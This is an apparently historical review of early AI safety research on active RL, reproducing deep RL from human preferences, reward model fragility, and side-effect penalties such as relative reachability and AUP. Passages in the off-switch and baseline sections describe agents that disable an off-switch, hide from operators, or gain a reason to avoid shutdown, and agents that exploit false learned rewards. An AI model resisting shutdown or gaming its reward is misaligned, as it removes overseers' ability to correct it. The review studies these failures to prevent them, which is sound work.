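The clearest negative result is that the usual exploration methods fail. Under optimism, a common method, an agent assumes that uncertain rewards are high and plans as though that were certain. Under Thompson sampling, one of the methods Aslanides tested, it does the same with a randomly chosen hypothesis. An agent that is certain of the rewards has no reason to query them, so under either method it never does. Learning from experience also fails, because a queried action always returns c less than the same action without a query, so the agent learns to stop querying.

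Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule for bandits that estimates both the cost of enough queries to change the agent's mind about which arm is best and the loss it can expect if it commits now. The agent keeps querying while the cost is smaller than a set multiple of the loss. In tests with query costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across the two costs. On small MDPs, the best method varied by environment, and in one environment never querying did remarkably well when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues called the work preliminary and warned against treating the tests as a rigorous evaluation.

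Schulze and Evans started with an existing planner, BAMCP, which simulates many possible futures before each action. With enough simulations it should find the best strategy, but in practice it almost never queried. Its simulated agents queried but then acted too randomly to benefit from the information, so querying looked like a waste. Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated agent learn from its queries. With 200,000 simulations per decision, it came close to the best possible score on the two-armed bandit once it had more than about 15 pulls, while BAMCP did little better than chance.

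| Test | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Choice at the end, 5 states, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Choice at the start, 5 steps, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The numbers are average returns. First-N queries each action the first N times the agent takes it in a given state, and the mind-changing rule is a version of the one by Krueger and colleagues. Schulze and Evans's method, BAMCP++, did best on the random problems, which each had five states and three actions. It did clearly worse than First-N on the problem in the last row, where the agent's first move affects everything after it. There, the planner had to search a far larger tree of possible futures with the same number of simulations, which explains why the method would be hard to scale beyond very small problems.

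### Semi-supervised RL and the 2016 list

Active RL closely matches one proposal in *Concrete Problems*. To study scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments in what they called semi-supervised RL, where the agent sees only some of its rewards but is scored on all of them. They thought the most interesting version was one where the agent requests the rewards it sees. Such an agent should make few requests and need little total training time.

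The Oxford papers make this problem precise. They attach a penalty to each request, which gives the agent one quantity to maximize and makes it possible to work out when it should stop asking. They also show that the standard exploration methods fail, which is not in the list. Active RL therefore extends the list in substance, but it cannot be shown to be a response to it. Neither paper cites *Concrete Problems*, and the list's discussion of semi-supervised RL came largely from an earlier informal essay by one of its authors.

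However, the Oxford papers leave out much of what Amodei and colleagues wanted. The Oxford agents worked in problems with a handful of states, far simpler than the Atari games he and his colleagues had in mind. The agents also had no easily measured substitutes for the reward, such as visible dirt for the cleaning robot. Krueger and colleagues assumed that the agent sees a reward immediately and can ask only about what it has just done, so in practice a person would always have to be on call. Learning from human preferences, which Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others demonstrated on Atari in 2017, avoids this by training a reward model on judgments that people make afterwards.

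### Later use

Later researchers have made modest but traceable use of active RL, mostly as a way of stating the problem. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) name both Oxford papers among the few earlier works on rewards that an agent cannot always see. They also point out that active RL lets the agent see any reward by accepting a penalty, whereas real supervisors are sometimes absent and sensors break. Monitored MDPs, which Parisi and colleagues had introduced in 2024, therefore include a "monitor" with its own states. The agent might have to press a button or enter a room with a camera before it can see a reward, and some rewards may never be visible. Because these researchers identified what the Oxford definition could not express and worked with a broader one, their work is better evidence of influence than a citation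 alone.

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) removed exploration from the problem. Their learner starts with a fixed set of recorded behavior that contains no rewards, and chooses which states to have labeled. They cite Krueger and colleagues as having a similar motivation, but explain that their own learner can request the reward for any recorded state, not only those an exploring agent reaches.

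In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (November 2026), Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva trained a reward model on the requested labels and used it to fill in the missing rewards. Their method selects states where the model is uncertain and from which the agent can reach valuable states. In two mazes and a simulated running task, it reached 95 percent of the performance possible with full feedback after labeling between 0.15 and 0.71 percent of the states, while a fourth task required 3.17 percent. In the larger maze, a method that selected states by uncertainty alone needed almost 19 times as many labels. Krueger and colleagues had argued similarly in 2016 that an agent should seek information that improves its decisions, not a complete picture of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues cite both Oxford papers but compare their method with newer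 ones, so the 2016 question has lasted better than the algorithms. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) also cites both Oxford papers.

The same question has come up in the training of language models, apparently independently. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which math problems should get a verified answer when a model must otherwise learn from the majority vote of its own attempts. With verified answers for 20 percent of the problems, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 43.6 percent on six math tests, compared with 44.6 percent with all the answers and 36.5 percent with majority votes alone. Wang and colleagues believe theirs is the first work on choosing labels for this kind of training, and they cite neither Oxford paper.

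There is less evidence that later research built on *Trial without Error*. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes it as a way to train agents "without a single catastrophe", which was true of Pong and Space Invaders but not of Road Runner. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) also cites it. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to interrupt a robot, which action to substitute and when to hand back control, with a person as a fallback. This agent's role is close to the Blocker's, but it keeps learning alongside the robot. The similarity alone does not show that the idea came from Oxford, since research on interactive imitation learning also produced methods for deciding when a person should take over.

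## Reproducing deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017 to 2018

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an alternative to active RL. Their method trains an agent on people's judgments of short recordings of its behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent could learn Atari games this way with human judgments on less than 1 percent of its experience. Two of the paper's six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, and the method addresses the problem they had called scalable oversight in that paper.

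Matthew Rahtz then spent about eight months rebuilding the method as a side project. He did not set out to add anything to it, so his project is a good test of whether a reproduction alone can influence a field.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method trains two neural networks at once. One is the agent's policy. The other is a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like what the agent is doing. Three processes run in parallel:

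1. The agent acts, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software shows a person two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent uses the updated model.

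To learn from a comparison, the reward model has to turn its rewards into a prediction about the person's choice. It assigns a reward to each moment and adds these up over each clip. If the totals are S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂))

Suppose the totals are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The model's probability that the person picks the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. In the second case, training pushes the second clip's rewards up and the first clip's down.

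Only the difference between the totals matters, since totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. The comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the rewards. The software rescales the rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before the agent trains on them.

People also make mistakes. If someone presses the wrong key when the totals are 10 and 0, the loss is about 10, and training would distort the model's rewards to fit the mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people choose at random 10 percent of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of any choice from falling below 0.05, so the loss from one mistake can't exceed about 3.

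Christiano and his coauthors also trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their rewards, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. They wrote that the software would ideally ask the question with the most valuable answer, and cited the Oxford work on active RL. That citation shows that the Oxford idea reached the new method, though Leike had co-written both papers.

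Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human judgments, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the true reward, because people gave it credit for any progress toward passing other cars. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior for which nobody had written a reward function, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

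People had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the beginning, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally endlessly. They estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labor at the US minimum wage.

### Eight months instead of three

Rahtz had read that reproducing papers was a good way to improve at machine learning. His account, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), is mostly about why the work was much harder than he expected.

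Rahtz had three milestones. The first was to train a dot to move to the middle of a square, a task he designed to be easy, and the second was to play Pong. In both, the computer generated the comparisons from the true reward. In the third, a person's comparisons taught the agent to drive alongside other cars in Enduro, one of the new behaviors in the 2017 paper. Rahtz shortened the episodes so that the weather never changed, because changes in the background had confused the original agent.

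He reached all three milestones but did not try to match the paper's scores, and he left out the robotics tasks and most of the Atari games. This partial reproduction showed that someone outside the two companies could make the method work.

Rahtz had expected the reproduction to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic. It took about eight, partly because other commitments came up. Most of the working time went into debugging. Getting the moving dot to work took four times as long as writing the first version of the code.

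The worst delay came from a missing normalization step, which rescales numbers to a standard range before a network uses them. Rahtz fed the screen images to both the policy and the reward model but forgot to normalize them for the reward model. Training failed for a couple of months, and the cause was not obvious because the reward model was predicting the comparisons accurately. Training improved greatly when he replaced each image with the difference between successive images. He wanted to know why this helped rather than simply keep the change. Subtracting one image from the next removes the static background, and this led him to the missing normalization.

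Another bug involved dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing examples. The reward model should process both clips in a pair identically, but Rahtz's code switched off different parts for each clip. Correcting this broke training completely, although the model predicted comparisons as accurately as before. In both cases, the most obvious test of a reward model, its accuracy at predicting comparisons, did not show whether an agent could learn from it.

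| Computing service | Time used | Cost to Rahtz |
|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | 150 GPU hours and 7,700 CPU core-hours | $650 |
| FloydHub | 292 GPU hours | $200 |
| His university's cluster | 1,500 hours on 4 to 16 CPU cores | None listed |

Rahtz's total of $850 is 34 times the $25 that Christiano and colleagues reported as the compute cost of one Atari run. Their figure covers a single run of finished code, while Rahtz's also includes failed runs during development.

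Near the end of the project, he also took settings that had worked for the moving dot and ran them three more times. They worked only once. If the true success rate was one in three, three runs of a correct program would all fail about 30 percent of the time, so a programmer could easily throw out working code. Each Pong run took about 10 hours on 16 processor cores, and testing an idea with three runs cost about $15.

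Rahtz concluded that the project had improved his engineering a lot but had done very little for his research ability, which was what he had wanted to improve. He thought the harder part of research was finding interesting ideas that are concrete enough to test, and that he might have learned more by reading influential papers and writing critiques of them. To improve at both engineering and research, he suggested finding a paper with clean code and implementing an extension to it.

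### Rahtz's status

Rahtz's use of a university cluster suggests he was a university student or employee, but he did not say which. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) lists his affiliation as the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which belongs to the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. Neither source states a degree program, so it is unknown whether he was a master's student during the reproduction.

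Rahtz then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the center's notice *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019). Each intern worked on a research project with a doctoral student as mentor. Rahtz said in the notice that he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". He was still an intern when he attended the NeurIPS conference in December 2018, according to CHAI's news page. The reproduction may have helped him get the internship, but neither he nor CHAI said so.

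### What happened to the code

CHAI also adopted Rahtz's code. His program had fixed options for three environments and a built-in RL algorithm, so it was hard to use for anything else. In spring 2020, Cody Wild did most of the work of rebuilding it as a wrapper, software that fits around an existing environment and replaces its reward with the learned one. Researchers could then use it with other games and RL algorithms. The resulting repository, CHAI's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, credits Rahtz with most of the files and gives research at CHAI as the purpose.

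The CHAI repository also describes what Rahtz left out of the original method. He used one reward model instead of several, chose pairs of clips at random, asked for comparisons at a constant rate, and used only one of the paper's three techniques against memorization. He still reached his milestones. He also left out the assumption that people choose at random 10 percent of the time, because he saw no way to include it that would affect training. Including it in the loss does affect training. In the example with totals of 10 and 0, it reduces the mistaken choice's influence on the reward model to less than a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. CHAI's version also leaves out this assumption.

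The rebuilt software seems to have had few users outside CHAI. Ecosyste.ms shows 31 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and no changes after July 2021. Rahtz's own repository, *learning-from-human-preferences*, had 325 stars on SourcePulse. People who wanted to try the method could also use *rl-teacher*, a different implementation with a web page for collecting comparisons, which had 562 stars on SourcePulse. Its owner's username, nottombrown, suggests that it belongs to Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper.

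*DIY RLHF*, a later, simplified version for teaching, collects a batch of comparisons, trains the reward model and then trains the agent, one step at a time. The 2017 design runs these steps at once, so the networks keep training when the person takes a break and may fit the old comparisons too closely. Most current RLHF software is for language models. OpenRLHF, one such framework, had 9,435 stars and was still receiving updates in April 2026, according to OpenTrain's *OpenRLHF*.

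### Advice for newcomers

Rahtz's essay about the project may have reached more people than the code. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, put it first in a short reading list for engineers wondering whether they would enjoy machine learning work. Its guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), recommended reimplementing well-known algorithms to prepare for a job on a safety team, and estimated that learning to do so would take at least 200 hours. *Pong from pixels without reading Pong from Pixels* called Rahtz's essay very useful for choosing a project, but took its own project from another essay, by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI.

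The guide's main example is Daniel Ziegler, a software engineer who knew only basic machine learning at the start of 2018. On Amodei's advice, he and a housemate spent about six weeks reading 20 to 30 papers on deep RL and reimplementing a handful of algorithms. Ziegler then joined OpenAI's safety team and in 2019 was lead author of a paper that applied preference learning to language models. He had not reproduced the 2017 method, and nothing connects his decision to Rahtz's essay. Still, his case shows that reimplementing other people's algorithms could prepare someone without a research background to extend a safety agenda within about two years.

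Rahtz's reproduction had a more limited influence on the field. CHAI reused the code, and newcomers got an honest estimate of the time and money such work required. There is no sign that the reproduction changed which problems researchers considered important. They already had the original paper to guide that judgment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed a research program based on learned rewards, cites the original paper.

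### From reproduction to extension

At CHAI, Rahtz worked on a weakness of the method he had reproduced. People can compare only what the agent does, so their comparisons don't help if it never does anything useful. Rahtz and colleagues let the user steer the agent. The user first trains a few simple skills, then demonstrates the full task by choosing which skill to run next. Before each choice, the user sees a short video of what each skill would do. The chosen video counts as better than the others, so each choice also provides comparisons for a reward model.

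They tested this on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. After eight demonstrations, which took 15 minutes, the agent landed successfully in more than 90 percent of episodes in all three training runs. With 15 minutes of ordinary comparisons, the 2017 method succeeded in one run out of three. In the other two, the agent only learned to hover, because it never produced clips the user could have used to teach it to land.

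The comparison favors the new method because training the four basic skills had already taken about an hour. But the explanation for why the agents hovered does not depend on the time limit alone, and the interface was a new response to the problem, so the 2019 paper, unlike the reproduction, was an extension.

Rahtz continued this line of work at DeepMind. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), people watched first-person videos of an agent that was supposed to eat apples without touching red blocks or the edge of its platform. They drew a curve under each video to rate how well the agent was doing at every moment, from −10 to 10.

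### Repeating the language-model experiments

A later team could check its reproduction much more closely. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces the code behind Ziegler's 2019 paper, in which a language model learned to write text with a positive sentiment or vivid descriptions. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later name for preference learning. Costa Huang, who worked on the project, had a doctorate in RL according to the GitHub profile vwxyzjn, so this was not master's-level research.

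The team ran OpenAI's original code next to its own and obtained nearly identical learning curves. That is stronger evidence of a faithful reproduction than Rahtz's milestones, which showed only that the agents learned the intended behavior. But the original code was hard to run after four years. It needed eight GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each, a configuration that only one cloud service offered. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar data.

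Like Rahtz, the team found that small details mattered. The original code rescales the reward model's output to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both before and after training. If the raw rewards average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, the code multiplies each by 0.25 and subtracts 0.5. The team also found a probable bug in how OpenAI's code shuffled its data and a missing square root in a formula in a later OpenAI paper. These findings save time for others who implement the method, though they do not change the method itself.

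### Testing the reward on a new agent

Two CHAI interns, Lev McKinney of the University of Toronto and Yawen Duan of the University of Cambridge, asked whether a learned reward model could train a new agent from scratch, which neither reproduction had addressed. Researchers usually judge preference learning by the agent that trains alongside the reward model, but a model that has learned what people want should work for a new agent too. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that it often doesn't. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had tried the same test on Atari in 2018, but gave it only half a page and did not study the causes.

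McKinney and colleagues froze each finished reward model, trained a new agent on it and scored that agent by the true reward. In one experiment, in which a simulated robot learned to run, they varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agent got better but the new agents got worse.

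Their explanation is that a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips. The reward model then learns to tell good running from slightly better running, but gets few examples of how a robot goes from flailing to running. The original agent no longer needs help with that stage, but a new agent starts there and gets poor guidance from the reward model.

A second experiment used two rooms connected by a small doorway, with a true reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent usually stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and a single reward model sometimes wrongly gave high rewards there. Some of the new agents pursued these false rewards and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, the errors partly canceled out, and every new agent did at least as well as the original one.

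Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents. Rahtz had left it out because his early experiments suggested that training was more likely to succeed if he chose clips at random, which requires only one reward model. The benefit of averaging for new agents appeared only in a measurement that the 2017 paper had not made, so the interns' study counts as an extension even though it uses almost the same method.

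This evidence is too limited to show that Rahtz's Pong or Enduro reward models would have failed the same test. The comparisons were computed from the true reward rather than collected from people. Training the original agent for longer did not clearly make the failures worse in the small environments, and McKinney and colleagues did not know whether averaging would help in larger ones.

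## Measuring side effects: a graduate student's method and a laboratory's, 2018 to 2022

To address side effects, *Concrete Problems* had asked for a penalty that makes an agent leave its surroundings alone without needing a list of what is valuable there. Such a penalty would be more general than a reward model, which learns to protect a vase only if someone has compared clips in which a vase breaks. DeepMind published one such penalty, relative reachability, in June 2018. Alexander Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, developed another, attainable utility preservation (AUP). DeepMind and Turner then built on each other's work and tested each other's measures.

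Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the AUP paper as a chapter, so the method counts as student research. The idea was almost certainly his, since he had proposed it alone in a forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, before publishing it with two coauthors.

### What to compare the world with

At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, described penalties of this kind with one formula. At each step the agent receives:

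r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how much the two states differ, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for the broken eggs, but it will not break a vase just to save a few steps.

Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

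- The **starting state** is the state in which the agent began.
- The **inaction** baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The **stepwise inaction** baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing at its last step, but had acted as it really did before that.

As *Concrete Problems* had warned, the starting-state baseline makes an agent resist changes that other people cause, a behavior called interference. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a small sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the penalized agent takes the dish off the belt.

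The inaction baseline removes the agent's incentive to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would also have eaten it if the agent had done nothing. However, this baseline can make an agent undo its own useful work. In another environment, a vase on a belt will fall off and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns 50 points. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation and incurs a penalty at every later step. The agent therefore scores highest by rescuing the vase, collecting the points and putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

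The stepwise baseline penalizes each action only once, which avoids offsetting, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which uses a model of the environment to simulate what would happen if the agent stopped acting now and compares that with what would have happened if it had stopped one step earlier.

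With either inaction baseline, standing still costs nothing. If β is too large, the agent never moves.

### Relative reachability

The measure d matters as much as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues started from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

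Penalizing the agent by 1 − R(s; s′) when the baseline becomes hard to reach gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. This penalty fails in the box environment from "AI Safety Gridworlds". Even the safe sideways push is irreversible in a strict sense, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Pushing the box into the corner brings no larger penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route.

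Relative reachability instead looks at every state x in the environment and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of states. A box in the corner cuts the agent off from every state where the box is anywhere else, so this push costs more than the sideways one.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner measured side effects in terms of goals instead of states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes designers who give an agent a faulty reward function, see what goes wrong and then correct it. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something that the correct goal requires. Nobody knows the correct goal in advance, but damage to a factory's equipment would interfere with many different goals, probably including the correct one.

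The designer therefore supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total discounted reward it could collect under function i if it took action a now and then acted as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

To keep the size of the auxiliary rewards from mattering, the method divides by Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). The agent then trains on:

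R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

λ plays the same role as β. Turner and colleagues described it loosely as the designer's belief about how badly specified the reward might be.

The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases, to deter a robot from avoiding shutdown. A robot that is about to be switched off will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so hiding from its operators raises its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would not apply to hiding. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out, is that penalizing every difference can also discourage desirable changes.

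### A vase worked through both measures

Suppose a robot on the left side of a room has to get to the right side. It can walk straight across, which breaks a vase and earns 1 point, or walk around the vase, which earns 0.9 because it is less efficient. For simplicity, each crossing counts as one step. The room has four states, because the robot is on the left or the right and the vase is intact or broken. The discount factor is 0.9, and the baseline is standing still for one step. The table shows how reachable each state is afterwards.

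| State to reach | After standing still | After walking around | After breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right, broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

Relative reachability counts only decreases from the first column. Walking around loses 0.1 in the first row and 0.09 in the last, so the penalty is 0.19 / 4 = 0.0475. Breaking the vase loses 1 and 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9 / 4 = 0.475, ten times as much.

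In this example, AUP uses two auxiliary reward functions. One gives a point for every step that begins with the vase intact, and the other gives a point for every step that begins with the robot on the left. A point per step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Auxiliary reward | Stand still | Walk around | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Robot on the left | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

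Walking around changes the values by 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, and breaking the vase changes them by 9 + 0.9 = 9.9. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives penalties of 0.045 and 0.495.

With λ set to 0.67, the default weight in Turner's experiments, the robot scores 0.87 for walking around the vase under either measure. It scores 0.68 for breaking the vase under relative reachability and 0.67 under AUP. Under both penalties, the robot therefore scores higher for leaving the vase intact, even though neither formula includes a term for vases.

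The example also shows that AUP depends on its auxiliary set. If the only auxiliary reward were for being on the left, both routes would have a penalty of 0.09, and the robot would break the vase. Turner and colleagues drew a random number between 0 and 1 for every state, so almost every auxiliary function assigned different values to intact and broken states. They expected to need an enormous number of these functions if the values of different goals were unrelated, but five were enough in the box environment.

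AUP should also need less computation in large environments. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so an environment with a thousand states requires a million comparisons, while AUP learns one set of values for each auxiliary reward.

### Each side tests the other's measure

Turner began testing on DeepMind's environments early. In a follow-up post, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, he reported that one version of his agent interfered with the sushi and that another solved a box-pushing puzzle in only 14 of 20 runs. He suspected the sushi result came from how the agent learned its values, and later confirmed this.

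The 2019 paper used five gridworlds. The one with the box came from "AI Safety Gridworlds", the one with the vase on the belt came from DeepMind's side effects paper, and Turner and colleagues designed a new one with an off-switch. The other two came from *Preventing Side-effects in Gridworlds* (2018) by Gavin Leech, Karol Kubicki, Jessica Cooper and Tom McGrath, a project of AI Safety Camp, a volunteer program in which newcomers do research in teams. In one, a person paces across the agent's path, and in the other, a pallet moves toward a person. DeepMind later used a third environment from the project, with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. Both groups ran experiments in the camp team's environments, though neither described the team's results or its members' status.

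Turner and colleagues gave each agent 1 point for the task and a hidden penalty of 2 points for the side effect. They then changed one part of AUP at a time to see which parts mattered. DeepMind's revised paper similarly added AUP's measure to its own comparison and tested it with different baselines.

| Environment | Unwanted behavior | Turner and colleagues | DeepMind's revised paper |
|---|---|---|---|
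| Box | Pushes the box into a corner | AUP and relative reachability passed | Both passed with every baseline; plain unreachability always failed |
| Pacing person | Bumps into the person | AUP and relative reachability passed | Not included |
| Off-switch | Disables the switch | AUP passed with either inaction baseline; relative reachability, decrease-only AUP and starting-state AUP failed | With the inaction baseline, decrease-only versions of both measures failed; every penalty passed with the starting state |
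| Vase on a belt | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | AUP passed; relative reachability and AUP with the inaction baseline failed | Every penalty passed with the stepwise baseline; many failed with the inaction baseline |
| Pallet (Turner) or sushi (DeepMind) | Interferes with the belt or the pallet | Only AUP with the starting-state baseline failed | Both measures failed with the starting state and passed otherwise |

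The results agree closely, although each group ran its own code. The main exception is the off-switch test with the starting-state baseline, where Turner's agent disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, while DeepMind's agents left it alone. A difference in penalty weights may explain this, since DeepMind tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one for each environment.

DeepMind chose the best β by looking at the hidden performance function. This showed each penalty at its best, but a designer in a new environment would have no such score. Turner's best results depended on agents that had perfect models of their environments and could look nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. Its penalty compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step, which barely reduced the agent's options because it could still disable the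 switch at the second step. For an auxiliary reward of 1 point per step for staying on, this comparison penalized the agent by only 1 point, while a comparison with actual shutdown would have penalized it by 250.

Relative reachability failed two of Turner's five tests, but this is little evidence against the measure itself, because Turner and colleagues had tested it with the inaction baseline and a penalty on decreases only. They expected it to pass all five with their own choices of a stepwise baseline and absolute differences. In DeepMind's revision, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did as well as AUP on the vase, sushi and box tests, which supports their expectation for those three. DeepMind had no results for that baseline on the off-switch test because its code assumed a deterministic environment.

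Turner's main contributions to the comparison were the stepwise baseline, the penalty on increases and the off-switch test. DeepMind adopted the baseline and added "stepwise" to the title of its revised paper. It also extended Turner's rollouts, which had covered one future moment, to all later moments. The code in DeepMind's *Side effects penalties* includes attainable utility as an option.

The first version of DeepMind's paper also influenced Turner and colleagues, who adopted its separation of baseline from measure. They showed that relative reachability is a special case of AUP, though Barnett wrote in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019) that Turner had not originally set out to generalize it. Both methods extend the 2016 list, which had no comparable measure and no experiments to separate the causes of failure.

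### Objections to the baselines

DeepMind soon turned against the stepwise baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave the example of an agent that leaves a house to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the front door stays open. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalized. Once the door is open, however, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The older inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world where the agent never left home, so the agent gains by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the inaction baseline.

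Their new method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The agent gets credit for a task only if both it and an imaginary copy that had done nothing since the start could still reach the goal. An exact version avoided all side effects in the environments where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. On that puzzle, a neural network approximation of the method averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

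Returning to the inaction baseline also brought back the problem of the rescued vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argued in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that agents should undo some effects but not others, a distinction neither baseline makes. Closing the door undoes a step that was only a means to the task, while putting the vase back on the belt undoes what the task was meant to achieve.

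Krakovna and colleagues had proposed letting the agent undo anything while rewarding it for every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. First, the states that follow completion can still contain harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also make it pursue those states despite the harm. Second, many tasks have no clear point of completion. Third, an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal model to identify the consequences of the task and protecting only those, but did not test this.

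The penalty has another weakness. If an agent driving on a winding road stops acting, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats changes nothing, so the penalty ignores it. Krakovna and colleagues had pointed this out themselves. In slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna listed the car example among the open questions, along with whether measuring side effects was useful at all if agents could learn to avoid them from human feedback.

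The disagreement is partly about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues wanted it to represent safe behavior. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues had treated it as whatever happens by default, even if the default is bad, because the agent is not responsible for outcomes it did not cause. That reasoning works for the sushi, which the customer was going to eat anyway. It is much less convincing when the agent is already driving a car, because letting go of the wheel is itself a choice with consequences.

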